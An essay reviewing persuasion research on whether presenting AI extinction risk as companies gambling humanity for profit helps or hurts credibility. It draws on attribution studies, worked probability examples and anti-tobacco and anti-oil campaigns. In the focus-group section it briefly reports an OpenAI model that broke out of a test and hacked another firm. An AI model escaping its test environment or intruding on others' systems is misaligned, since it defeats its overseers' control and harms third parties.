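The headlines made people somewhat more willing to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. The average rise was 0.28 points on a five-point scale, equivalent to 28 in every 100 people moving up one point and the rest staying where they were. The effect was small, but people saw only five headlines and a few lines of text, without anything like MIRI's full argument. It appeared in both studies that used the five-point scale, though the evidence on the ten-point scale was weak.

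The question behind those numbers combined what AI could do with what it will do. Participants said how likely they thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the harm. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this problem after the first study, and it was one reason they added separate questions. The consistent effect was on beliefs about capability, and someone who accepts that AI could kill everyone may still be confident that it won't.

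The studies mainly tested the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. The best evidence for it comes from the second study, where people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 lower. That drop narrowly missed the significance threshold after adjustment, and the third study, with more participants, found no sign of it. In the first study, the extinction headlines increased people's belief that AI could cause immediate harm, though that result did not hold up either.

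*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post sympathetic to extinction warnings, concludes that the distraction claim isn't true. Its writer also points out that Hoes promoted the study with the phrase "sci-fi doom", which suggests that any bias she had was against such warnings. In the University of Zurich press release, Hoes said more cautiously that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. Her wording fits the evidence better than the post's, because a few headlines can't show what years of coverage would do.

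Participants in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. But they rated the two about equal in impact, even though existential harms could end humanity. Perhaps many people read a phrase like "existential threat" without picturing anyone dying. This partly supports Seismic's claim that extinction is too abstract for most people to grasp, and is also a reason to describe the danger explicitly.

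The results are consistent with the message tests, because someone can choose a message about jobs over one about extinction every time and still be slightly more inclined to believe in the risk of extinction after reading a headline about it. Seismic and Social Change Lab's findings are more relevant to a campaigner who needs signatures this month, and Hoes and Gilardi's to one who wants people to take the danger seriously.

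Hoes and Gilardi's figures also provide a baseline for testing the profit-versus-humanity frame. If five headlines that mentioned company profits as well as extinction raised belief by less than a quarter of a point on the same scale, mentioning profits would be making the headlines less persuasive. Hoes and Gilardi didn't test this. They varied what AI might do but not the motives of the people building it.

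### The missing comparison

None of these experiments tests the profit-against-survival frame separately. Researchers would have to give two groups the same account of the danger and tell only one of them that companies are running the risk for money. Seismic and Social Change Lab compared different topics, as did Hoes and Gilardi. Blue Rose Research's tests of populist videos measured support for Democrats, not belief in the danger.

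One organisation does seem to advise against talking about company motives. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a guide for researchers and campaigners, recommends moving away from "narratives centered on corporate interests and inevitable harms". It suggests explaining how people can design AI openly to reduce bias and serve the public good. A story about companies that will kill everyone for profit has both features the guide warns against. But "centered on corporate interests" could equally describe stories that flatter the companies. The guide also concerns the social effects of AI, such as bias, where better design is a natural remedy. Someone who thinks nobody knows how to build superintelligence safely can't honestly tell readers that better design will solve the problem.

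The research behind the guide includes a randomised test of different definitions of AI. FrameWorks Institute's *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes how 250 people first defined AI in their own words and rated their understanding of it. Each then read one of five definitions, which all explained how AI finds patterns in large amounts of data but differed slightly in structure or wording. This kind of experiment can help a writer explain what AI is, but it can't show whether accusing companies makes readers more or less willing to believe a warning.

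A writer can combine approaches, though. Hoes and Gilardi's results suggest that raising extinction does little to reduce concern about nearer harms, and Seismic's suggest that nearer harms are the better opening. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with current problems, then moving to emerging ones and finally to catastrophe. The middle step could matter a lot, because a real system that escaped its makers' control is much easier to picture than extinction. But members of the public who came to read about jobs or electricity bills may stop before they reach the part about extinction.

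## Whether a profit motive makes a company's warning more or less credible

Much of what newcomers hear about extinction comes from the people who build and sell AI. The heads of the leading laboratories signed the one-sentence warning in 2023, and several of them called for slower development in September 2026. A newcomer who thinks profit motivates these companies may see such a warning as an admission against interest, a statement that damages the person who makes it. A car dealer who tells a customer that the brakes are faulty, for example, has no obvious reason to lie. Or the newcomer may see the warning as advertising, as Serazio and Seymour do. The profit-versus-humanity frame draws newcomers' attention to the companies' profits, but they still have to decide whether the warning helps or hurts those profits.

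A profit motive probably makes a company's warning more credible in some ways and less credible in others. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) pointed out that executives who describe AI as immensely powerful, even dangerous, reinforce the idea that only a few companies can build it safely. Such talk helps them raise funds but frightens consumers. Angelo (2026) reported in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’* that by April 2026 the policy chief, Chris Lehane, was asking industry leaders to tone down their rhetoric. He would have had little reason to ask if frightening people were simply good for business.

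Politicians who want to regulate AI prefer to treat the warnings as admissions. Common Dreams (2026) quoted a senator who wrote that the people building the technology "admit that it could threaten the future of humanity". The word "admit" implies that they would rather not have said so. Most Americans don't seem to think the warnings are a marketing stunt. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that only 26% of respondents to a September 2026 Politico poll thought AI leaders were giving them for that reason.

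### Discounting and augmentation

Around 1970, the social psychologist Harold Kelley described two principles that cover both reactions. Under the discounting principle, people give a possible cause less weight when they can see another cause that would explain the same event. Textbooks such as Lumen Learning's use the example of an expert witness paid by one side's lawyers. The fee could explain the testimony, so the testimony is weaker evidence about the facts. Under the augmentation principle, people give a cause more weight when the event happened despite something that should have prevented it. If the paid witness says something that hurts the side paying him, the facts were presumably strong enough to outweigh the fee.

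A newcomer who thinks fear of AI attracts investors will give Sam Altman's warning less weight, while one who thinks fear attracts regulators will give it more. Both responses are reasonable given what each newcomer believes about Altman's incentives.

Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken tested these ideas in 1978 with a story about a river. Wood describes the experiment in her master's thesis, *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (1978). In the story, the main employer in a small western town could either overhaul its waste disposal and risk financial trouble, or make gradual changes and risk ruining the river for good. A lawyer running for mayor spoke in favour of protecting the river. Some participants learned that he had earlier ties to industry or to environmental interests. Some learned that his audience was either company workers or a crowd of environmentalists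 and businessmen who depended on tourism.

The speech was more persuasive when it went against the lawyer's background or his audience's views. When he had environmental ties, participants thought he was sincere but that his background had distorted his view of the facts, which the researchers called a knowledge bias. They judged him insincere as well as unreliable when he was speaking to environmentalists, because they thought he was telling the audience what it wanted to hear. The researchers called this a reporting bias.

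Critics accuse people who warn about AI of both reporting bias and knowledge bias, and each accusation takes different evidence to answer. They allege reporting bias when they say that Altman talks about doom to impress investors, and knowledge bias when they say that AI researchers have frightened each other by talking about superintelligence for years. Jacob Coxon gave up his unvested equity when he left Anthropic, which is a good answer to the first charge. Answering the second would take evidence about AI systems, because a person can sacrifice a great deal for a mistaken belief.

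An AI executive's position differs from the lawyer's in two ways. First, the lawyer only gave a speech, whereas the executive warns that his product could kill everyone and keeps building it. A newcomer may decide that he gave up little by giving the warning. Second, a speaker gains credibility only by saying something the listener didn't expect. Wood complained that few of the earlier studies had checked what their participants expected. Someone who has never followed AI probably expects a chief executive to praise his product, so a warning will be a surprise, but someone who has heard these warnings since 2023 expects another one. If the warnings are credible because they are surprising, they should become less credible with repetition, even if nobody accuses the companies of hype.

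### How much an unexpected speaker gains

Other experiments had similar results. *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion*, in Rozenberg Quarterly, describes one from 1966 in which a criminal who argued for stronger law enforcement was very persuasive. Petty, Fleming and colleagues (2002) wrote that research had consistently found that people put more trust in speakers who defy expectations, and consider what those speakers say more valid.

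People may trust a speaker more without changing their minds, though, and the evidence on persuasion is patchier. For example, in Wood's thesis, 288 female psychology students read interviews with a fictional student, Jim H. In the first interview he argued either for unlimited free speech or for limits on it, while a control group learned nothing about his views. In the second he discussed whether to restrict pornography on campus, and always took the side the reader opposed. When Jim went against his earlier principles, the students thought the facts had influenced him more and rated him as less biased.

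Their own opinions changed much less clearly. The overall difference between groups was only marginally significant, and neither the surprising Jim nor the predictable one differed reliably from the Jim whose background was unknown. (Wood reverses the direction of the effect in one sentence of her results, but she writes in her discussion that the surprising Jim was more persuasive, which fits the ratings of bias.) An earlier study by Koeske and Crano had similarly found that a speaker who said what people expected lost a little credibility but was as persuasive as someone they knew nothing about.

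These results suggest that a newcomer who learns of an executive's financial stake might believe his warning only slightly less than if they knew nothing about him. They also suggest that presenting the warning as a confession would do little to help campaigners.

Wood had expected the surprise to be useless if Jim's position was too extreme, because readers wouldn't believe that the facts could justify it. So in some versions Jim guessed that the campus possibly should, or possibly shouldn't, allow pornography, and in others he said it definitely should or shouldn't. The definite versions changed opinions about as much as the hesitant ones, although the students thought the definite Jim was less objective. That is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to speak plainly about extinction. But the claim that everyone could die is much harder to accept than a firm opinion about pornography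 on campus, so Wood's worry may well apply to it.

She also asked students to write down the arguments they remembered. Those who had read the surprising Jim remembered fewer than the control group. Wood argued that people who can see that a speaker isn't biased feel safe accepting his conclusion without studying his reasons. In an earlier experiment, Eagly and Chaiken found the opposite with topics that mattered more to the students, such as their job prospects, so the result may depend on how much people care. If it does apply to AI, some newcomers will believe a whistleblower's warning without being able to explain why AI might be dangerous, and could easily lose that belief when they read a sceptical article.

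Suspicion can also fade. Hovland and Weiss (1951) discussed the sleeper effect, in which a message changes opinions more after some time has passed than it did at first. One hypothesis was that people initially reject a message because they distrust the speaker's motives, but later remember it without connecting it to the speaker. Someone who dismissed Altman's warning as a sales pitch might therefore find it more plausible months later, though this is less likely if articles about extinction keep mentioning him.

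### What the two suspicions do to a newcomer's estimate

The invented newcomer who thinks there is a 10% chance that advanced AI would be deadly can show how much depends on what she thinks profit explains. She is less trusting here than in the earlier calculation, and thinks there is a 30% chance that companies would go ahead with a deadly system and a 90% chance that they would go ahead with a safe one. She also thinks they would warn the public 80% of the time if the danger were real and 20% of the time if it weren't. The calculation assumes that if she already knew whether AI was deadly, learning that a company had warned the public wouldn't help her guess whether it would build.

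Her starting odds are 1 to 9. The warning is four times as likely if the danger is real, and continued building is a third as likely, so the odds become

(1/9) × 4 × (1/3) = 4/27,

which is a probability of about 13%. Here is how that changes when she decides that profit explains what the companies do:

| What she thinks profit explains | Chance of a warning if AI is deadly / safe | Chance of building if AI is deadly / safe | Her estimate |
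|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.3 / 0.9 | 13% |
| The building | 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.8 / 0.9 | 28% |
| The building and the warning | 0.8 / 0.8 | 0.8 / 0.9 | 9% |
| The warning | 0.8 / 0.8 | 0.3 / 0.9 | 4% |

Her estimate more than doubles if she applies the frame only to building AI. If she also applies it to the company's warning, her estimate falls below where it started. Lovely wants his readers to have the first reaction but risks causing the second.

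The frame can leave the newcomer more worried than before even if she suspects the companies of a fair amount of hype. If profit explains why they are building AI, her estimate of the risk stays above 13% as long as she thinks a company with a harmless product would issue the warning less than about 53% of the time.

The last row of the table describes someone who has read that the warnings are advertising but still thinks companies would probably hold back from building something deadly. Explaining the profit motive for building raises her estimate from 4% to 9%. She already suspects the warnings are advertising, so the frame can't give her that idea. This makes it safer to use with cynics than with people who have never thought about why executives give these warnings. That is a little surprising, because campaigners might expect cynics to be the most likely to dismiss it.

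The independence assumption is doubtful. A company that believed in the danger might feel it had to choose between warning the public and building. Given her figures for a deadly system, between 10% and 30% of companies would do both, whereas independence implies 24%. If the figures for a safe system stay the same, her first estimate could be from 6% to 16%.

Research on discounting may explain why some people treat a suspicious warning as false. In *Discounting in Multicausal Attribution*, Shaklee and Fischhoff (1977) found evidence that people look for causes only until they have enough to explain an event, and ignore or dismiss the rest. The paper cites earlier experiments in which people who knew that one cause was present became confident that another was absent, when they should only have been unsure. A newcomer who reasons this way would conclude that a company's warning is false because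 the company has a financial reason to give it.

In Shaklee and Fischhoff's final experiment, people discounted less when they were more motivated and had to confront their own discounting. A writer who uses the frame could try something similar by stating that a warning can be both good for business and true. It is unclear whether one sentence would be enough.

### Why people rejected the 2023 statement

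If distrust of motives is a common reason for dismissing the danger, people who reject a warning should mention it. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* describes a survey in which 1,101 Americans read the Center for AI Safety's sentence, then said whether they agreed and why. The researchers sorted the comments of the 342 who disagreed into themes. A comment could count under several:

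| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36.0% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable enough, for example because it isn't sentient | 5.0% |
| The idea is science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

Distrust of motives isn't among the themes Rethink Priorities reported. The last theme came from just two people, so if more than a handful had called the statement a marketing ploy, Rethink Priorities would probably have reported that too.

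Two of the quoted comments mention companies, and neither fits the theory of the frame's critics that distrust leads to dismissal. One person who thought people should embrace AI still found the worries about it understandable, because technology giants had let social media run amok by not holding themselves accountable. Another was confident that "companies who create AI clearly can control exactly what it does", since they had managed to filter out sexual and illegal content. Two comments don't prove much, but the first person's distrust made the danger easier to believe, while the second dismissed it partly out of trust in the companies' competence.

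Distrust might not have come up because participants may have seen the statement without signatures, as Rethink Priorities prints it. Many of them then wouldn't have known that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed it, so they couldn't have suspected those signers' motives. The survey also dates from 2023, before the many essays about AI companies' sales pitches. Participants came from an online panel, those who disagreed had a median age of 30, and Rethink Priorities didn't weight the results to match the population. It also warns that people may not know why they hold their opinions, so the reasons they give could be rationalisations.

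The survey is better evidence about the extinction argument. Far fewer of these people thought the danger was science fiction than thought it was distant or less serious than nuclear war and climate change. A story about corporate greed answers neither of those last two objections, though it might help slightly with the first of them if the writer explains that the companies are racing and may soon build dangerous AI.

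### Three executives and one real incident

Engagious, cited earlier for its advice to start with current problems, is the only source here that showed ordinary people executives' warnings and then removed them. It ran focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women on 28 and 29 July and 13 and 20 August 2026. In these dial tests, participants turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each part of a message.

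In the July round, the script told participants to worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had all warned of it, and they ran companies making the technology. This clearly appeals to the idea that people are more credible when they speak against their own interests. Engagious reports that liberals found it fairly convincing and conservatives found it unconvincing.

In August, the researchers replaced the three men with the story of the OpenAI model that broke out of a test and hacked into another firm. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious says the story had a sizable effect. In July, participants had seen catastrophic risk as guesswork or fearmongering, but in August both liberals and conservatives found it plausible.

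It isn't clear why the executives' warnings failed to persuade conservatives. Distrust of powerful companies doesn't seem to explain it, since that should have made liberals harder to convince. Blue Rose found that Harris voters were about twice as likely as Trump voters to think the system was rigged. Liberals may have taken the warnings as admissions because they already thought badly of the companies. Conservatives, who Engagious says mistrusted bureaucracy, may have resisted because they could see that the argument was leading to regulation. The script also named all three executives together, so a conservative who liked Musk but disliked Altman would have had trouble responding to it.

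Kelley's principles help explain the advantage an incident has over an executive's warning. An executive could warn about a harmless product because the warning is profitable, but a profit motive wouldn't make one of his models break into another company's computers. People can still argue over what the incident means, as Melanie Mitchell did, but they are then arguing about the model rather than Altman's character.

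These focus groups are weak evidence, however. Engagious doesn't say how many people took part, and focus groups are usually small. There was no control group, so nobody knows how August's participants would have responded to July's script. The researchers also changed other parts of the script between rounds. They added an acknowledgement that the danger sounded like Hollywood science fiction, and participants responded by mentioning *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. They also replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with a claim that it is dehumanising, which participants received better. Any of these changes could have made people more receptive. Engagious names no sponsor, but its scripts argued for regulation, so the sponsor may well have wanted it, which is a reason to discount the findings a little.

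A result from July complicates the question of credibility, because participants supported all six policies in the script, including a switch to turn AI off in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives supported the policies even though the executives' warnings had failed to convince them of the danger.

### Whom newcomers trust

If newcomers are suspicious of executives, it might be safest to quote somebody else. For the Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the polling firm Bryson Gillette asked 2,000 American adults whom they trusted for guidance on AI safety. University researchers were the most widely trusted source, followed by international bodies, and about one person in five trusted nobody. The Future of Life Institute campaigns against unsafe AI development, but it is hard to see how that would have affected this answer.

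The pollsters also tested what people knew about current AI. About 15% of them, roughly 300 people, scored low. They trusted company executives and engineers as much as they trusted researchers at universities and nonprofits, and their first choice to decide how companies should develop advanced AI was the companies themselves. High scorers preferred scientific organisations, and 26% of them trusted no one for guidance on safety.

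Low scorers are probably the closest match in the survey to a lay audience, and many of them don't seem to distrust AI executives. They may believe a warning from Altman as readily as one from a professor until somebody tells them about his financial interests. Using the frame with these readers could therefore create the suspicion that discredits the warning. But they may be less trusting than they appear, because careless respondents get the knowledge questions wrong and also seem to trust everyone about equally. The low scorers were also younger and less likely to have gone to college, which could explain some of the difference.

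Trusting a company's warning is also different from trusting the company to regulate itself. In a June 2026 poll for AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), voters preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%.

People can be suspicious of independent messengers too. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic received early investment from some of the AI safety movement's most influential donors, including the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the early Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn. An opponent can use this to suggest that campaigners who take these donors' money are helping Anthropic. David Sacks calls the whole network the "Doomer Industrial Complex". A newcomer who has learned to ask who profits from a claim can ask the same about the campaigners, and will usually find a financial interest, such as a university researcher's grants or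 a book that a departing employee may be selling.

No published experiment seems to have compared an executive, a departing employee and an independent scientist giving the same warning about extinction. The nearest studies measured people's concern before and after they saw news items. *AI x-risk in the news* found that concern rose by an average of 1.5 points after items from The Economist and CNN, and by 0.9 and 0.7 points after a Fox News article and video. The researchers suggested that reputable outlets may be more effective, but the outlets had published different stories, so the content could explain the difference. A study of American and Dutch audiences, described in *Paper Summary*, has the same problem. It included a video of Elon Musk, who has companies to promote, and one about the physicist Stephen Hawking, who had none, but the two videos didn't present the same message.

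It wouldn't be difficult to test whether a speaker's financial stake changes how people react to a warning about AI. In the forum discussion of *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, a commenter worried that people might be put off because most of those warning about AI are nerdy white men. David Moss, who wrote up the study, replied that an experiment with different messengers would be relatively straightforward to run. He doubted the commenter's theory because women in his surveys were more supportive of regulating AI than men were. Those surveys couldn't show whether people would react differently to a speaker with shares in the company, which is a separate question from whether the speaker resembles the audience.

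## What campaigns against the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries show

The best-measured campaign to blame an industry for a deadly product is "truth", an American campaign against teenage smoking. While its advertisements were on television, researchers surveyed tens of thousands of young people about cigarette companies, health risks and smoking. The results help show whether blaming companies makes people believe a product is dangerous or only dislike the companies. There is much less evidence on campaigns against oil companies. Neither industry closely resembles AI developers, several of whom publicly warn about the danger themselves.

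### Body bags outside Philip Morris

In 1998 the main American tobacco companies settled lawsuits brought by 46 states. The settlement created the American Legacy Foundation, which took a Florida campaign called "truth" nationwide in February 2000, with an initial budget of about $100 million a year. The campaign was aimed at people aged 12 to 17 who might take up smoking. *Getting to the Truth* (Farrelly, Davis and Yarsevich, 2002) explains that its designers assumed teenagers smoke to show independence and rebelliousness, so they offered the tobacco industry as a better thing to rebel against.

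In the best-known advertisement, "Body Bags", young people pile 1,200 body bags outside the New York headquarters of Philip Morris and announce through a megaphone that tobacco kills that many people every day. In "Hypnosis", two men drive around a rich neighbourhood looking for tobacco executives and play them a tape: "Selling a product that kills people makes me uncomfortable." *Turning negative into positive* (Apollonio and Malone, 2009) describes other advertisements that pointed out how companies profited from killing their customers, a message very close to the profit-versus-humanity frame. Some advertisements dealt only with disease and didn't attack companies.

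Philip Morris was running its own campaign, "Think. Don't Smoke", in which wholesome teenagers explained why they had decided against smoking. Researchers used it as a comparison, but it left out addiction and long-term health effects as well as the industry's conduct, so the two campaigns differed in much more than whether they blamed the industry.

### A fifth of the decline

*Getting to the truth* (Farrelly, Healton and colleagues, 2002) compared telephone surveys from just before the "truth" campaign launched and ten months later. Teenagers who had seen the campaign held stronger views against tobacco. Those who had seen the Philip Morris advertisements generally didn't, and they were more open to smoking.

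After ten months, the anti-smoking campaign "truth" had changed teenagers' opinion of the tobacco industry more than their intentions to smoke. *Media Campaigns and Tobacco Control*, Slater's review for the National Academies, reports that the more of the campaign's advertisements teenagers recognised, the more they agreed with criticism of cigarette companies and the less they thought that smoking made people look cool. Teenagers who recognised more advertisements also had lower intentions to smoke, but this association was only marginally significant.

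Teenagers who already hated tobacco companies may simply have remembered the advertisements better. Slater thinks this is less of a worry because the same method gave opposite results for the two campaigns. That is a good reason to doubt that non-smokers remember every anti-smoking advertisement, but a weaker reason to doubt that people who dislike an industry remember attacks on it.

Farrelly and others avoided the problem of memory in a 2005 study, *Evidence of a Dose-Response Relationship Between truth Antismoking Ads and Youth*. They matched a national survey of about 50,000 school pupils a year, from 1997 to 2002, to the amount of advertising in each of 210 television markets. They measured advertising in gross rating points, the percentage of the target audience that an advertisement reaches multiplied by the average number of times it reaches them. An advertisement that reached 60%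 of a city's teenagers five times each would score 300. The campaign relied on cable channels, which far more households had in some places than in others, so exposure varied a lot.

CrimeSolutions, an American government site that rates prevention programmes, sets out the results. The share of pupils who had smoked in the previous month fell by 7.3 percentage points between 1999 and 2002, to 18.0%. The researchers estimated that without the campaign it would have fallen by 5.7 points, to 19.6%. The campaign's share of the decline was therefore

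(7.3 − 5.7) / 7.3 ≈ 22%,

or about 300,000 fewer young smokers. There was little sign of an effect in spring 2000, a few months after the launch, but a clear one a year later.

The researchers controlled for cigarette prices, household incomes and state spending on tobacco control, but places with more cable television could still have differed in ways the researchers didn't measure. Slater also notes that the evaluators were close to the campaign. One of them, Cheryl Healton, ran the foundation that paid for it. Slater cites a separate study of state anti-smoking campaigns, which used a similar method with more controls and also found less smoking where there was more advertising.

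The 22% is probably a fair estimate of what "truth" achieved, but nobody can say how much of it came from blaming companies. The advertisements also covered death and addiction, and used rebellious teenagers to deliver the message. Farrelly, Davis and Yarsevich found that young people responded better to messages about industry manipulation, and to messages about long-term harm, than to the styles Philip Morris used, and "truth" relied on both kinds of message.

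### Beliefs about companies, beliefs about danger, and smoking

*The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs* (Davis, Farrelly and colleagues, 2009) comes closest to answering whether blaming an industry makes a danger more believable. The study followed 16,327 pupils in seven communities through three surveys between 2000 and 2002, and compared those who often remembered seeing a campaign with those who rarely or never did.

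Their results are odds ratios. The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and a ratio above 1 means the odds were higher among pupils who often remembered the campaign. An asterisk marks a result that wasn't statistically significant. Pupils counted as high risk if, at the start, they had tried smoking or were open to it.

| Outcome at the last survey | Pupils | "truth" | "Think. Don't Smoke" |
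|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks cigarette companies try to get young people to start | High risk | 1.29 | 0.97* |
| | Low risk | 2.11 | 0.99* |
| Thinks a pack a day carries moderate or great risk | High risk | 2.57 | 0.84* |
| | Low risk | 2.46 | 1.03* |
| Thinks one in three who start by 18 will die of it | High risk | 1.84 | 1.02* |
| | Low risk | 2.03 | 1.41 |
| Now intends to try a cigarette soon | Had no such intention | 0.48 | 1.76 |
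| Now intends to smoke within a year | Had no such intention | 0.85* | 1.02* |
| Has started smoking | Non-smokers | 0.75 | 1.19* |

All three kinds of outcome changed with exposure to the "truth" campaign. Surprisingly, among the teenagers the campaign most wanted to reach, belief in the danger of smoking a pack a day rose the most, far more than suspicion of the tobacco companies. If, for illustration, 60% of those who rarely saw the campaign held each belief, the odds ratio of 2.57 for the danger of smoking would mean that 79% of those who saw it often held that belief. The ratio of 1.29 for suspicion of the companies would mean 66%.

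This is encouraging for people who want to use the profit-versus-humanity frame, because a campaign famous for attacking companies went along with more fear of the product, not just anger. But the advertisements also told teenagers how many people tobacco kills. Someone who learned from "Body Bags" that tobacco kills 1,200 people a day would probably have come to fear it more even if the bags had been outside a hospital instead of a tobacco company.

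Another difficulty is that the impressive figures in the table come from what pupils remembered, while the randomized part of the study showed no significant effect. Davis and colleagues had planned a stronger test, in which they matched communities and randomly chose which would get extra "truth" advertising. In two of them, they raised it to at least the national average. Pupils there were only modestly more aware of the campaign, and the outcomes studied did not differ significantly between communities. Seven communities are too few to rule out a real effect.

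How long the effects last is also uncertain. CrimeSolutions describes a 2009 study that followed 8,904 young people and credited "truth" with about 456,000 fewer smokers by 2004. *Exploring How Exposure to Truth and State-Sponsored Anti-Tobacco Media Campaigns Affect Smoking*, which used data from 2002 to 2017, found no evidence that seeing such campaigns in the last year of school affected whether people had started smoking by 19 or 20. It suggests that the effects may fade, and that young people had been moving from television to social media. Florida legislators had cut the original campaign's funding to almost nothing by 2003, and *Changes in Youth Cigarette Use* reports that youth smoking there later rose.

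### What happened when researchers chose the advertisements

Slater describes two experiments in California, with 1,667 and 2,194 pupils, in which researchers assigned pupils to see different kinds of advertisement. In the first, advertisements about the tobacco industry's marketing and its profits from disease and death didn't significantly reduce intentions to smoke, and neither did those about the health consequences. Advertisements about harm to other people, the unhappy lives of smokers, and ways to refuse a cigarette did. In the second, true stories of people whom smoking had hurt cut intentions to smoke by 35%, while criticism of the industry again had no significant effect.

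The industry advertisements in the first experiment made pupils rate the health risks of smoking as more severe. Because the researchers assigned the advertisements at random, this is better evidence than the surveys that attacking an industry can strengthen belief in a danger. But the same pupils were about as likely as the others to say they would smoke, so strengthening a belief doesn't necessarily change what people intend to do.

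The researchers thought that Californian teenagers might have grown tired of this kind of advertising after seeing it for years. Slater adds that an experiment tests particular advertisements, some of which may be badly made, and leaves out the conversations teenagers later have about them. But most people who encounter the profit-versus-humanity frame will read one article or watch one video, so they are more like the Californian teenagers in the experiment than those who saw "truth" on television for two years.

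Philip Morris unintentionally produced some of the most useful evidence. Apollonio and Malone found a company report from June 2000 on focus groups that had watched the advertisements. Most participants thought the main message of "Body Bags" was that smoking kills, and the report concluded that the advertisement drew more attention to the product than to the manufacturer. But in 2003 Philip Morris argued that "Body Bags" and "Hypnosis" violated the 1998 settlement, which banned the foundation from "vilification" of companies, because they attributed malevolence or indifference to tobacco companies. It did not object to an advertisement that only compared deaths from tobacco with deaths from murder, suicide and car crashes.

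The focus groups suggest that an advertisement can accuse a company and still leave people thinking about the danger, as long as the danger is what they see on screen. "Body Bags" did this without a speech about greed. A writer on AI could do the same by describing what a system did when it escaped its makers' control, and spending only a sentence or two on the company's commercial reasons for carrying on.

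### Blaming oil companies

Evidence on messages that blame fossil-fuel companies comes from a poll and randomised tests of messages that only partly resemble those. YouGov ran the poll in 2021 for the Guardian, Vice News and Covering Climate Now. According to CleanTechnica's *89% Of Democrats, 42% Of Republicans Believe Big Oil To Blame* (2021), 28% of Republicans said oil and gas firms bore the greatest responsibility for climate change, and 35% said the firms were somewhat responsible. Fewer Republicans than that accepted that the world was heating up.

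So some people apparently blamed the industry for a problem they didn't believe in, which looks like redirection. But the question may have encouraged that answer. Someone asked how responsible oil companies are for climate change may answer as if climate change were real, just as people can say who would be to blame if a bridge fell down.

The pollsters then had people read that Exxon knew about climate change by 1977, refused for decades to acknowledge it and promoted misinformation, much as tobacco companies had lied about smoking (Truthout's *Here's How Conservatives Can Be Convinced to Blame Big Oil* quotes the text). Before reading this, 19.6% of Republicans and 60.2% of Democrats called oil and gas companies completely responsible for the climate crisis. Vice's *Even Republicans Can Be Convinced That Big Oil's to Blame* reports that Republicans were more willing to hold the companies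 responsible afterwards.

e-mc2.gr's *Fossil fuel messaging has won over Republican voters, poll reveals* reports that even after hearing about the deception, most Republicans said that the public and the government should not hold the companies accountable. Comparing answers before and after people read a text is weak evidence that the text changed anyone's mind, because people may just be trying to please the pollster. The reported change was also in blame, which is different from believing that the planet is warming.

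ScienceUpFirst's *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* summarises a randomised experiment with 13,000 Americans. The most successful message told people that scientists agree about human-caused climate change and warned them about fake debates meant to hide that agreement. It strengthened their beliefs, but the messages didn't raise donations to environmental causes. Warning people about fake debates is similar to accusing the companies that helped pay for them. But the message also described the scientific agreement, which is a strong reason to believe in the danger, so the result doesn't show what the warning added.

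A related technique did less well against other industries. *Competing with big business* describes an experiment in which 6,000 people read messages in favour of policies to control alcohol and sugary drinks. Some versions included inoculation, which means warning people in advance about misleading arguments they are likely to hear from the other side. Compared with a control message, these were the effects on support for the policy:

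| Message | Change in support | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Standard arguments | +0.11 | 0.137 |
| Standard arguments and inoculation | +0.09 | 0.249 |
| Standard arguments and a story | +0.19 | 0.012 |
| All three | +0.10 | 0.157 |

Only the version with a story and no inoculation had a significant effect, and it was tiny. None of the versions with inoculation or a story significantly changed what people believed about the industry. The message designed to weaken the industry's arguments didn't produce much hostility, although campaigners sometimes worry that attacking an industry will produce only anger. Readers may already have had firm views about drinks companies, or a few paragraphs may have been too little to change their minds.

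### Denying a danger and announcing one

Tobacco and oil companies told people not to worry. In January 1954 American cigarette makers placed an advertisement in 448 newspapers that questioned the research linking smoking to cancer and promised that their products were safe. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ordered tobacco companies to publish corrections about the harms they had hidden, according to *Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements Among US Adults*. After years of appeals, the first corrections appeared on prime-time television in November 2017. The fossil-fuel industry helped pay for campaigns to cast doubt on climate science, according to *Understanding the Political and Psychological Roots of Climate Misinformation* (2025).

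In both cases, independent scientists had found the harm and the companies denied it. People who learned why the companies denied it lost a reason to doubt the scientists. Suppose a teenager has heard what doctors say and thinks there is a 90% chance that smoking is deadly. Then she hears the cigarette companies deny it. She thinks they would be half as likely to deny it if it were true as if it were false, so her odds fall from 9:1 to 4.5:1, and her estimate falls to about 82%. When she learns that they would deny it either way to sell cigarettes, her estimate returns to 90%.

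With AI, the same discovery can have the opposite effect. The newcomer who had gone from 10% to 31% on hearing the companies' warnings went back to 10% when she decided that the companies would issue them whether or not they were true. Both women discounted what a company had told them, which made one more worried because she had been reassured and the other less worried because she had been frightened.

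AI companies also reassure the public. Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang played down the danger, and even executives who warn about it usually imply that their own company can handle it. These reassurances are the closest AI equivalent of the tobacco industry's 1954 advertisement, and a profit motive is a good reason to distrust them. Bernie Sanders's letter of August 2026, which accused companies of breaking their safety promises, is closer to the campaigns against tobacco than an essay that presents the companies' warnings as proof of their greed.

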